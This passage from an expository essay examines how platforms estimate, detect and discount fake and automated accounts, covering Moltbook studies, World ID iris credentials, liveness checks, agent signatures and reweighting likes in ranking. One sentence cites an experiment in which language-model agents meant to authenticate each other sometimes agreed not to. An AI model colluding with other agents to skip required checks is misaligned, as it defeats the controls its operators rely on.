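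This comparison has a serious weakness, because anyone who posted before the shutdown and soon after it has a gap of about two days in their record. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one 48-hour gap, has a CoV of about 1.2, which puts it in the human-influenced group despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the one that the shutdown caused. The shutdown may therefore have created some of the irregularity that Li used it to test.

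The paper is also inconsistent. In one passage human-operated agents return first, and in another scheduled agents do, supposedly because they needed no manual reconfiguration, even though the restart reset every agent's token. The dates in the methods section imply a shutdown of about 68 hours, and the 36.9% baseline conflicts with the 54.8% in the main results. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

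The conclusion about the viral stories is more plausible than the exact percentages. Li traced six themes to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. Posts against humanity began with an account in the unclear group. They fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that the theme needed human effort, although interest in a joke may simply have faded. Phrases such as "my human" came from suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions.

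#### Four accounts, twelve seconds apart

Li found much clearer evidence of coordination among four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to 5 February. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. The accounts replied about 12 minutes after a post appeared, on average, so some short gaps would arise by chance. But if two independent accounts each commented at a random moment in a post's first 24 minutes, the median gap would be about seven minutes.

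Timing revealed a connection between the four accounts that a search for similar wording would have missed. Each account's comments were more varied than an ordinary account's, and comments from different accounts in the group were no more alike than comments from the same account. But timing cannot show whether one person ran all four accounts or several people used the same script.

The CoV test is useful in fewer cases than this kind of comparison because it requires a known schedule. Li knew from Moltbook's instructions how an unattended agent should behave. On an ordinary platform, low variation might come from a script or from someone who posts every morning at eight. An operator who knows about the test can also defeat it by prompting an agent at fixed times or by adding random delays to a script, as the Zurich team did on Reddit.

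Later research on Moltbook avoided the question of which accounts were autonomous. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) studied 202,213 posts from April and May 2026. A tenth of the accounts wrote 78.1% of the posts, and the busiest account posted every 3.4 minutes on average for 15 days. Cha and Kim treat such volume as evidence of automation but say they cannot verify that every account is non-human.

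### How common are fake accounts?

Platforms publish estimates of prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake, and counts of the fake accounts they remove. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. It took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Both figures rose, but they do not show whether operators created more fake accounts, Meta found more of them, or both.

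Estimating the prevalence of fake accounts requires a sample and a way to label it. If reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and label 500 as fake, the estimate is 5%, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points from random variation. But if they recognise just half of the fakes and make no other errors, the true figure is 10%. A larger sample would reduce the random variation but would not correct for the fakes that reviewers miss.

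#### The argument over Twitter's 5%

For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetisable daily active users, the daily users it could show advertisements to. Elon Musk disputed this figure in 2022 when he tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy the company. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, replied that staff reviewed thousands of randomly sampled accounts each quarter using private data such as network addresses and phone numbers, so he did not think outsiders could reproduce the estimate.

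Musk's lawyers used Botometer to argue that as many as a third of visible accounts might be false or spam. Twitter answered that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's account as a likely bot. Musk completed the purchase that October, before any court had ruled on the dispute.

The two sides were also counting different groups. Suppose 1,000 accounts visit a platform in a day and 50 of them are fake. Only 200 accounts post anything, but 40 of those are fake. The platform can truthfully report that 5% of its visitors are fake, while an outsider finds that 20% of the accounts that post are fake. For a ranking system, even 20% may be too low, because each fake account may post or like far more than a person does.

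#### Wikipedia's missing readers

Better bot detection can change earlier traffic figures. Around May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed an unusual rise in apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil. It updated its bot detection, reclassified its traffic from March to August, and concluded that much of the increase in May and June came from bots built to avoid detection. After the correction, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

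The earlier figures had counted those bots as readers. The foundation investigated because traffic from one country rose suddenly, but it would have had no such warning if the bots had made up a steady share of traffic. Reclassification corrects only the errors that the new detector can find, so the revised human total may still include some bots.

### Why removal counts do not show what was missed

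Facebook can ban more fake accounts in a year than it has users because operators keep creating new ones. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports that this happened in several years, according to VAB, a trade group for the television advertising industry. VAB counted 6.5 billion bans in 2019 and 3.5 billion in 2025. The fall could mean that fewer people tried to create fake accounts or that more fake accounts escaped removal.

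Facebook's 1.1 billion removals of fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 amount to about 12 million a day. If every fake account survived for eight days, roughly 100 million would be present at any time. The same number would be present if Facebook removed 99% of them almost immediately and the other 1% survived for a little over two years. The removal total is the same in both cases, but the long-lived accounts in the second have far more time to build a history that a ranking system counts in their favour.

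In evidence to the UK Parliament, Meta said that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted against in one quarter before any user reported them. This is a share of the accounts Meta caught, not of all fake accounts, so it doesn't measure recall. If the software and users had both missed another 100 million fake accounts, the figure would still be 99.9%. Meta also said it had disrupted six networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the first half of 2026, but that count doesn't show how many networks were operating.

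Some removed accounts are genuine. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Facebook has also removed authentic accounts on purpose. Under the policy Gleicher announced in 2019, it would remove every account, real or fake, that was directly involved in a domestic campaign that relied on fakes. Removals therefore aren't clean labels for training a bot detector.

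#### X's campaigns of 2026

X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a July campaign, during which it posted live updates for 24 hours, according to Montti's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026). The updates gave a rare view of enforcement as it happened, but spam operators could read them too. *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that by October X was also asking flagged accounts to prove that a real person was present.

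A large number of accounts may also have little influence. In August X said it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 bots, 200 of which had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher then found that most of the bots X blamed for the opposition to data centres had received no engagement.

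This is good evidence that few people responded to the bots' own posts. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because TechRadar says the network also amplified posts by real Americans. A bot with no followers can still like someone else's post, and that like counts towards the other person's engagement figures.

#### Bait for bots

An outsider can estimate how much a platform misses by collecting suspicious accounts independently, then waiting to see which ones the platform acts against. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues did this on X in March 2024. Twice a day, their decoy account posted a sentence naming a cryptocurrency wallet, such as "I need help with my metamask account". Other posts mentioned hacked accounts, drugs or money transfers. Bots that search for these words replied with offers of help, and the researchers recorded 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts.

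They separated harmless bots, such as those offering graphic design, from scams. By the end of December, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the type of campaign. At least a third were still on the platform nine months after answering an obvious trap. This comes closer to measuring recall than any removal total does, and unlike the purchases of fake engagement, it tested bots already looking for victims. But the sample contains only bots that respond to particular words, so X might do better or worse against other kinds.

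These bots also show why investigators compare several traces. Their replies were paraphrases of each other, which helps them avoid a filter for identical messages. The operator could vary the wording freely but still had to send victims somewhere, and two of the accounts sent the decoy to the same fake support address.

Regulators can ask for evidence that outsiders cannot collect. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts created to post large volumes of scam advertisements. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can contest it. It is compatible with Meta's 99.9% figure because it concerns accounts that Meta did not catch. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, which would give Meta information about who is paying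 for the advertisements that is not in their performance data.

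## Trials of credentials and checks that a person is present

Verifying advertisers, as the Commission suggests, means asking people for evidence instead of drawing inferences from their behaviour. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for extending this to ordinary accounts. A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person who has not received one from the same issuer before, without revealing the holder's identity. The paper's main authors came from universities, non-profit groups and technology companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

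Adler and colleagues think AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. A credential relies on these two limits rather than on how human an account seems.

The alternatives all have faults, in their view. Subscription fees fall hardest on poorer users. Software that recognises AI-written text misses a network of fake accounts that only repost what people wrote. Uploading a passport reveals the user's identity, when the site only needs to know that the user is a person, and AI can fake the accompanying selfie.

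Adler and colleagues accept that someone could hand their one verified dating profile to an AI and use it for a scam, and they do not promise to remove AI from verified accounts. They argue that one deceptive profile does less damage than a thousand, and that a site that bans the profile's owner can stop them from returning under a new name.

### How a personhood credential works

Suppose Maria wants to join a forum that allows one account per person. She first applies to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a person and that it has not already given her a credential. She may not have to appear in person, because a passport shows that she went through an in-person process before.

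Adler and colleagues leave the choice of cryptography open. In one common design, Maria's phone holds a secret number that the issuer never learns. When she joins the forum, the phone combines this number with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym, such as 4F9C. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential and that the phone calculated it correctly, without revealing anything else.

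If Maria tries to open a second account, the same number and forum name give 4F9C again, and the forum turns her away. On a dating site, her phone would produce an unrelated pseudonym, such as B207. The two sites could not match these pseudonyms even if they and the issuer pooled their records, though they might still link her accounts through her browser or email address.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls access. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, Maria can open three accounts. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts then needs the credentials of at least 334 people, whereas without credentials the operator might need only one person and a script.

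Credentials must also expire or require periodic checks, because owners can lose them, sell them or have them stolen. If lost credentials are easy to replace, people can collect several by falsely reporting losses, but if replacement is hard, someone who loses a phone may also lose access to their accounts.

These schemes still need a trusted authority, as Douceur concluded any large system does. The cryptography protects Maria's privacy and stops her from reusing a credential, but an issuer can still fill the forum with fake accounts by giving credentials to invented people.

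### An iris scan for each person

World ID is the largest system of this kind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, originally called Worldcoin. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises and turns the iris patterns into a binary code. A server compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, codes from two random irises differ in about half their bits, while adding heavy noise to an image changes fewer than a fifth of the bits in its code.

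Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives World's own count of 17.9 million sign-ups in April, about 1.1 million of them in North America. In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in World, said that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people and that more than 39 million had joined the wider network. The Orb count is the relevant one for a site that wants unique people.

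#### How often the scan goes wrong

A false match occurs when the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and rejects them. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise a returning person and gives them a second ID. False matches become more common as enrolment grows, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone enrolled, but false non-matches do not, because they depend only on the comparison with the person's own earlier scan.

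The white paper includes three sets of error rates for a single eye. One, from the computer scientist John Daugman, has a false match rate of 1.1 in 10 million and a false non-match rate of 0.014%. At these rates, if 18 million people have enrolled and the system rejects a newcomer when either eye matches, the newcomer has about a 98% chance of being wrongly rejected. If the system rejects only when both eyes match, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the chance falls to about one in 4.6 million. World therefore needs to require a match in both eyes before rejecting a newcomer.

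That rule makes it easier to enrol twice, because an error in matching either eye is enough. With Daugman's rates, about one repeat applicant in 3,600 would succeed. The white paper gives rates for an algorithm from the company NEC, which has fewer false matches but a 4.5% false non-match rate. With those rates, about one in 11 would succeed. World says that its own algorithm performed much like Daugman's at the time of writing. Nobody can check this claim by counting duplicate IDs, because the system would already have rejected any duplicates it could recognise.

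An applicant might also try to fool the camera, and the iris error rates don't account for this. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* treats it as a separate source of error that depends on how well the Orb detects such attempts.

Ordinary face recognition would be far worse at finding duplicates. *Iris entropy capacity* gives one false match per 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark across images of widely varying quality. At that rate, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to include two whom the system confuses with each other. This matters because World also offers weaker checks, based on a selfie or a government document, and each service chooses which to accept. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb.

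#### Regulators' decisions

World used to recruit people by giving them its cryptocurrency, and several authorities objected. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data in May 2025 because payment had induced people to consent. A year earlier, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had told World to stop scanning, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

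The Philippine regulator reached both conclusions in an order dated 23 September 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the regulator found that payment amounted to undue influence and that proving someone is human did not require the scans. World's local operator said it would ask for reconsideration and argued that the order could deprive millions of Filipinos of protection from scams, according to Lagare's *World App, Orb ordered to stop PH data processing*.

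### Wallets, phone numbers and devices

A government that already keeps identity records could issue credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital wallet by the end of 2026, though people don't have to use it. The wallet holds official identity data and documents such as driving licences, and its owner can reveal a single fact, such as being over 18.

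The wallet can show that the state has identified its holder. Whether it can also stop someone from opening two accounts depends on what a website asks for. Wallets must let their owners generate pseudonyms, which do not limit the number of accounts if a person can generate a new one for each. To limit each person to one account, the site would need either an identifier that stays the same for each person, which makes tracking easier, or a scheme like Maria's.

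Phone numbers and payment cards are much easier to obtain in bulk. Adler and colleagues note that virtual numbers can receive verification codes and virtual cards can pass payment checks. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022. That range leaves the size of the trade very uncertain, but sellers evidently could supply accounts despite these checks.

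Device attestation is harder to fake. A chip in a phone signs a message stating that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered the app. An operator can't pass this check by simulating a thousand phones on one server, but can still pass it with real phones. If a used phone costs £50 and a platform accepts five accounts from it, the check adds £10 to the cost of each fake account. The operator pays this once and can sell the phone afterwards.

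Limits on devices also differ from limits on people. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* tells users whose phone has been used for too many verifications to try another, including a friend's or relative's. This helps families that share one phone, but it means passing the check does not connect an account to a particular person.

### Checking for a person now

A script may now be running an account that belonged to a person last year. Liveness detection addresses this by testing whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the test checks for signs that the camera is pointed at a photograph or other imitation.

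In October 2026, X began asking users for proof that a person is present. X says it may ask for this after "unusual or automated-looking activity" (quoted by MediaPost). The user must record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera.

A second check like this can greatly improve an imprecise detector. In the invented example from earlier, a detector flags 450 of 500 bots and 475 of 9,500 people. If 90% of the flagged bots fail the liveness check and 98% of the flagged people pass it, the platform suspends 405 bots and about ten people. Precision rises from 49% to 98%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%, and the 50 bots that the detector missed are never checked.

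The calculation assumes that the bots take the check without human help. If the operator instead hired somebody to pass it for all 450 accounts, at ten seconds each, the work would take 75 minutes and cost £3.75 at £3 an hour. The platform would then suspend ten people and no bots.

X could detect this if it kept the selfie videos and found the same face in all of them, though comparing many faces produces false matches. A hand wave reveals less about the user, so it gives X little to compare. Face ID doesn't help either, because an app receives only confirmation that the face matched one registered on that device.

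Meta sometimes requests a video selfie when it suspects that someone has taken over an account, and the user can let Meta compare the video with the account's photos, according to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. This comparison tests whether the person resembles the account's owner, which X's hand wave would not. A fake account would also pass if its photos showed its operator.

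World ID for Zoom checks both that a participant is a unique person and that they are present. According to Torpey, it compares the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant's picture. The badge stays on the account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. It is therefore strong evidence that the right person was on camera at the time of the check, but that check may be a month old when a colleague relies on it.

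### Agents that identify themselves

An honest AI agent doesn't need to pass as a person and can sign its requests instead. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. Amazon complained partly that the Comet agent did not identify itself. A signature would identify an agent more reliably than the line of text browsers send to identify themselves, which any program can copy.

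*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant authenticate an agent, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a signed mandate to record what the user has authorised. The mandate includes a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details that changes if anyone alters them. If the user signs for one kettle at £30 and the agent submits an order at £35, the codes do not match and the merchant can refuse the order.

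A mandate can also be much broader. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who permits an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent could make 500 trades of $100 within that limit, and Alice would have authorised them all without choosing any individual trade.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, with signatures, investigators do not need to settle whether an agent is "the same" one over time, because they can trace the key that signed a harmful action to a person responsible for it. This works best for a single agent. When an agent hires other agents, each should receive no more authority than the one that hired it, but in April 2026 *AI Identity* (2026) found no deployed standard for checking such a chain of hires.

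Software must also enforce the check rather than leave it to the agents' judgement. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents that were supposed to authenticate each other occasionally agreed not to.

The same paper points out that one-person-one-account rules do not carry over to agents, which have no biological identity. One person can run a thousand agents, each with a valid signature. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to their owner's personhood credential, which would show a site that the agents share an owner without revealing the owner's name. The thousand agents could then count as one voter in a poll.

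The table sets out what each check can establish, assuming that nobody has defeated it technically.

| Check | A human | A unique human | A human present now | A human who chose this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID from an Orb | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, with rare matching errors | Only with a fresh face check | No |
| EU digital identity wallet | Yes, when the state issues it | Depends on what the site requests | Only if the owner unlocks it each time | Only for a request the owner approves |
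| Phone number or payment card | Weak evidence | No | No | No |
| Device attestation | No | No | No | No |
| X's liveness check | Yes | No | Yes, during the check | No |
| Agent's signature | No | No | No | No |
| Signed mandate for one purchase | Only if a person controls the key | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if the owner read and signed it |

### Verified people and actions they did not choose

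A credential records a fact about enrolment, and a liveness check shows that a person was present at one moment, so neither can rule out that something other than that person produced the next click. Suppose Maria has a valid credential and passes a liveness check at nine o'clock. A minute later, she starts an agent that likes 200 posts picked by an advertiser. The platform is right that a human owns the account, that she has no other account and that she was there a minute ago, but she has not seen any of the posts.

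A person can also choose an action without being present when it happens, for example by writing a post on Sunday and scheduling it for Monday morning. A platform that accepted only actions taken with a person at the keyboard would reject this post but accept 200 likes from a worker following a client's list.

People already lend and sell verified identities. FACEIT, a competitive gaming platform, makes some players repeat their selfie check when it finds suspicious activity. According to FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*, the rechecks are meant to stop people from buying verified profiles and from using another person's identity to verify a second account. Adler and colleagues cite a trade in photographs of people holding their passports. They also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI, to appear if a credential can verify unlimited accounts.

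Limiting each credential to one account makes renting more expensive, because the operator must pay a new person for each account. How much more depends on what people charge. The Kenyan and Philippine decisions suggest that the price could be low in some places. If a modest payment persuaded people to have their irises scanned, a similar payment might persuade some of them to rent out the resulting ID. This is a guess, because the regulators examined consent to scanning, not the rental of IDs.

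Frequent rechecks would help because the owner would have to keep coming back, but so would genuine users. Rechecks also cannot detect an owner who is willing to cooperate. Adler and colleagues concede this for a dating site that bans AI from verified profiles. To find members who still delegate their conversations, the site would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, so it would again be judging accounts by their behaviour.

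Account holders can also delegate to software without breaching trust. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that they have a right to let an agent use their accounts for them. They could withdraw permission at any time, and the agent could do only what they are already allowed to do. On this view, an agent that buys an account holder's groceries does not misrepresent who controls the account, even though no human clicks anything.

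A check can establish that a person chose an action only if it concerns that action. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues for linking biometric evidence of presence to deliberate approval of a specific step. Axios reports that World is developing such tools with the software companies Okta and Vercel. The approach suits bank transfers, where a few seconds' delay matters little, but is poorly suited to likes. Someone who likes 40 posts a day and takes five seconds to approve each would spend more than three minutes a day doing so, and would probably soon approve them without looking.

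Even careful approval does not show sincerity, since a paid commenter would approve the client's text too.

### Objections to verification

#### Privacy

The Philippine regulator stressed that people cannot change their irises as they would a stolen password, and warned that a single breach could expose someone to identity fraud for life. World replies that raw images need not leave the Orb. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, the system stores iris codes separately from profiles and wallet addresses, and users prove that they belong to the enrolled group without revealing which member they are.

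This is a good answer to the fear that websites will track people through their World ID. It is less reassuring about theft, because the system must keep some form of everyone's code to recognise repeat applicants. Adler and colleagues reply more generally that credentials do not have to use biometrics, but document-based services have their own privacy problems when they add face checks. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority fined the identity company Yoti €950,000 over biometric data, and that Yoti said it would halt its app there on 10 September 2026 while it appealed.

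#### Exclusion

Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Camera checks also exclude some people. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a survey of adults with facial differences in which 58% of those who had tried automatic passport gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never.

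A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. In laboratory certification, a face check from the company iProov wrongly rejected 0.14% of people, but the certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that the check always rejected, that group would account for most of the 0.14%.

Defenders reply that a site can offer several routes. India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025, and the US government's Login.gov service lets people prove their identity in person. Adler and colleagues also recommend making credentials optional for basic services, which reduces the harm but also the protection. Suppose a site has 9,500 people and 500 bots, and requiring a credential would keep out 450 bots and the 1,900 people (20%) who cannot or will not get one. If the site makes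 the credential optional, those 1,900 people stay, but the 450 bots stay too, mixed in with them.

#### Power of issuers

An issuer can refuse people, serve only the websites it likes, or create credentials for its own use. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, World's developer, Tools for Humanity, runs the server that determines whether each applicant is new, though the project says it wants to decentralise this work. Altman's position draws particular criticism because, as Torpey observes, one of his companies makes fake video easier to produce while another sells a way to prove that you are not a fake.

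Adler and colleagues propose audits, open-source software and competition between issuers. Competition lets a rejected applicant apply to another issuer. It does less to prevent false credentials, because a platform that accepts five issuers is exposed to fakes from the least careful one.

#### Anonymous speech

People may say less if they fear that a credential links their posts to their name, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Supporters of credentials reply that unlinkable pseudonyms protect speakers better than uploading an identity document, which is the likely alternative. Adler and colleagues cite a Chinese proposal to tie online activity to legal identities as an example of what institutions might choose if they have no more private option.

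That reply works for people who accept a credential and trust its cryptography, but not for those who refuse one. Adler and colleagues argue that once trustworthy owners verify their AI agents, people will start to suspect unverified agents. They count this as an advantage because it encourages verification without compulsion. But the same reasoning applies to human speakers, as they acknowledge elsewhere. If a dissident has no credential, readers may dismiss their posts as the work of a bot.

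### Laws that require disclosure

Governments can also require operators to disclose that an account is automated. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act's timetable, Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026.

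California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids passing off a bot as a person to people in the state in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break this law.

Such laws depend on operators who are willing to obey or expect to be caught, but the laws can still make detection slightly easier. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots and operators label 200 of them. Bots then make up 300 of the 9,800 unlabelled accounts, or 3.1%, down from 5%. The remaining 300 belong to the operators most determined to hide, so a detector that once caught 90% of bots may catch a smaller share of these.

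Adler and colleagues note that the bot-disclosure laws and bills they reviewed require people to reveal that they used AI, but not who they are. Under such a rule, one company could run a thousand accounts that all praised its products and label each one "automated" without revealing that it ran them.

For a ranking system, the larger gap is that these laws mainly concern communication. A script that only likes posts doesn't write text or hold conversations, and it may be too simple to count as an AI system under the EU's definition. Its operator could probably comply with Article 50 without disclosing anything, and the likes would still raise the posts' scores.

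## How authenticity can be written into an optimisation target

To stop undisclosed automated likes from raising a post's score, a platform has to change how it computes the score. Most accounts have no credential and will never face an investigation, but the platform can still estimate how likely they are to be authentic. To do this, it needs to know one outside fact about some accounts and how that fact relates to authenticity.

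### The anchor-variable method

Twitter tried this approach with a different latent variable, whether users value a notification. Twitter records what users do, but not whether they were glad to see something. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) wanted to choose notifications that users valued, not just ones they clicked. They looked for an anchor variable, a recorded signal whose relation to value they knew from outside the data. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification.

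Let V be 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. Let A record whether they press the button, and let B be everything else they do, such as clicking or replying. The objective is P(V = 1 | A, B), the probability that the user values the notification given all their recorded behaviour.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Among users whose other behaviour is the same, those who value a notification press the button at a different rate from those who don't.
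2. Pressing the button does not influence the other behaviours. This is plausible for something people usually do last.
3. Once someone has pressed the button, the actions that led them to press it give no further information about value.

Consider all the notifications that produced the same behaviour b. Let q be the share that users valued, and let r₁ and r₀ be the rates at which users press the button on notifications they value and don't value. The share on which they press the button is then

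a = r₁q + r₀(1 − q), so q = (a − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀)

Under the first assumption, r₁ and r₀ differ, so the equation has exactly one solution. The core of the identification theorem is that the recorded data and the anchor's two rates for each pattern of behaviour together determine P(V | A, B). Under the second assumption, the designers need separate rates only for the behaviours that influence the anchor. The third lets them calculate those rates from the probability of value after a button press, the overall share of valued notifications, and how common the influencing behaviours are among valued and unvalued notifications.

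Milli and colleagues guessed some of these quantities. They set the overall share of valued notifications at 50%. To estimate how people behave towards valued and unvalued notifications, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this step heuristic and advise care in using it.

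The researchers fitted the model to three days of notification data from millions of users. A click implied a 65% probability of value and a reply 93%. In an earlier version, which did not account for how clicking affects use of the button, a click implied only 32%, less than the 50% they had started from. People often clicked to find out what a notification was about before rejecting it, and the earlier version had treated those clicks as signs of dislike. The final results are plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with what users said they valued, although they recommend doing so.

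### A credential as the anchor

Milli and colleagues did not apply their method to authenticity, but the same equation works if V records whether a human runs an account and the anchor is a personhood credential. Suppose an audit finds that 30% of genuine accounts and 2% of automated ones hold a credential. Among accounts with a particular pattern of behaviour, such as replying to strangers 40 times a day, 23% do. The share of these accounts that are genuine is

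(0.23 − 0.02)/(0.30 − 0.02) = 0.75

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which is about finding test questions in AI training data, traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The platform can then score individual accounts. With this pattern, an account that holds a credential has a 98% chance of being genuine, and one without has a 68% chance. The platform can therefore still give some weight to people who cannot or will not get a credential.

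The estimate is reliable only for common patterns. Random variation makes the 75% uncertain by about three percentage points with 10,000 accounts, and by about 29 points with 100.

The calculation also assumes that the two audited rates apply to every pattern. If 40% of the people who reply this often hold a credential, the correct answer is 55%, not 75%. This assumption is harder to meet than it was for Twitter's button, because people get a credential before they act, not afterwards. If the platform gives credential holders more reach, they may post more, and patterns of frequent posting will then include more credential holders for a reason unrelated to authenticity.

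Rented credentials cause a worse error. Suppose operators rent enough to raise the share of automated accounts that hold one from 2% to 10%, and the platform doesn't notice. For a pattern that only bots produce, the platform calculates (0.10 − 0.02)/0.28 and concludes that 29% of the accounts are genuine. If an operator with 1,000 identical bots rents 100 credentials, the platform will give even the 900 bots without credentials a 22% chance each of being genuine.

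A new audit would correct this, because the formula gives zero once the platform enters the true rate of 10%. But if bots came to hold credentials as often as people do, the credential would no longer help tell them apart.

### When the platform has labels only for bots it caught

A platform without credentials could use its own confirmed removals as the anchor. A confirmed removal, like a press of "See less often", is strong evidence, but its absence is weak evidence. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an unlabelled case may be either a negative or a positive that nobody labelled.

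Suppose a platform has labelled 2% of its accounts as bots, all correctly. If it catches 80% of bots, then bots make up 0.02/0.8 = 2.5% of its accounts. If it catches only 20%, they make up 0.02/0.2 = 10%. The labels are the same in both cases, so the platform needs a further assumption or new evidence to tell which is true.

A common assumption is that every bot has the same chance of being caught. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) makes the equivalent assumption about audits for fraud. Under this assumption, the platform could take the accounts that show a pattern only bots produce and use the share of them it has caught as its recall for all bots.

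But labelled cases may be the more obvious ones, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of very active users, who are more likely to receive a label. If half of all bots are obvious and the platform catches 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, its overall recall is 45% and the base rate is 4.4%. A platform that measured recall only on the obvious bots would estimate the base rate at 2.5%.

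A random audit provides better evidence. The platform picks 1,000 accounts at random from those it has not flagged and investigates each one thoroughly, for example by asking for documents or interviewing the owner. About five will be bots if the base rate is 2.5%, and about 82 if it is 10%. Even investigators who recognised only half of the bots would find about three at the lower rate and 41 at the higher, so they could easily tell which rate was closer to the truth.

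The platform could also plant 100 automated accounts and see whether its detectors catch about 80 of them or about 20. An audit depends on the investigators' skill, and a planted test depends on how realistic the bots are, so agreement between the two would be more convincing than either result alone.

### Four ways to change the count

A platform that has some evidence of authenticity can use it in several ways. In an invented example, post A has 100 likes from people, 60 from one political camp and 40 from the other. Post B has 40 likes from people, 35 from the first camp and five from the second. It also has 200 likes from one operator's bots, which behave like members of the first camp. On average, the platform gives people's accounts a 90% chance of being genuine and the bots a 20% chance. As before, 30% of people and 2% of bots hold credentials.

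| What the platform counts | Post A | Post B | How the operator adapts | Post B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every like | 100 | 240 | No need to | 240 |
| Each like times its probability of being genuine | 90 | 76 | Gives the bots more human histories, which raises their probability to 60% | 156 |
| Likes from verified accounts only | 30 | 16 | Rents 20 more credentials | 36 |
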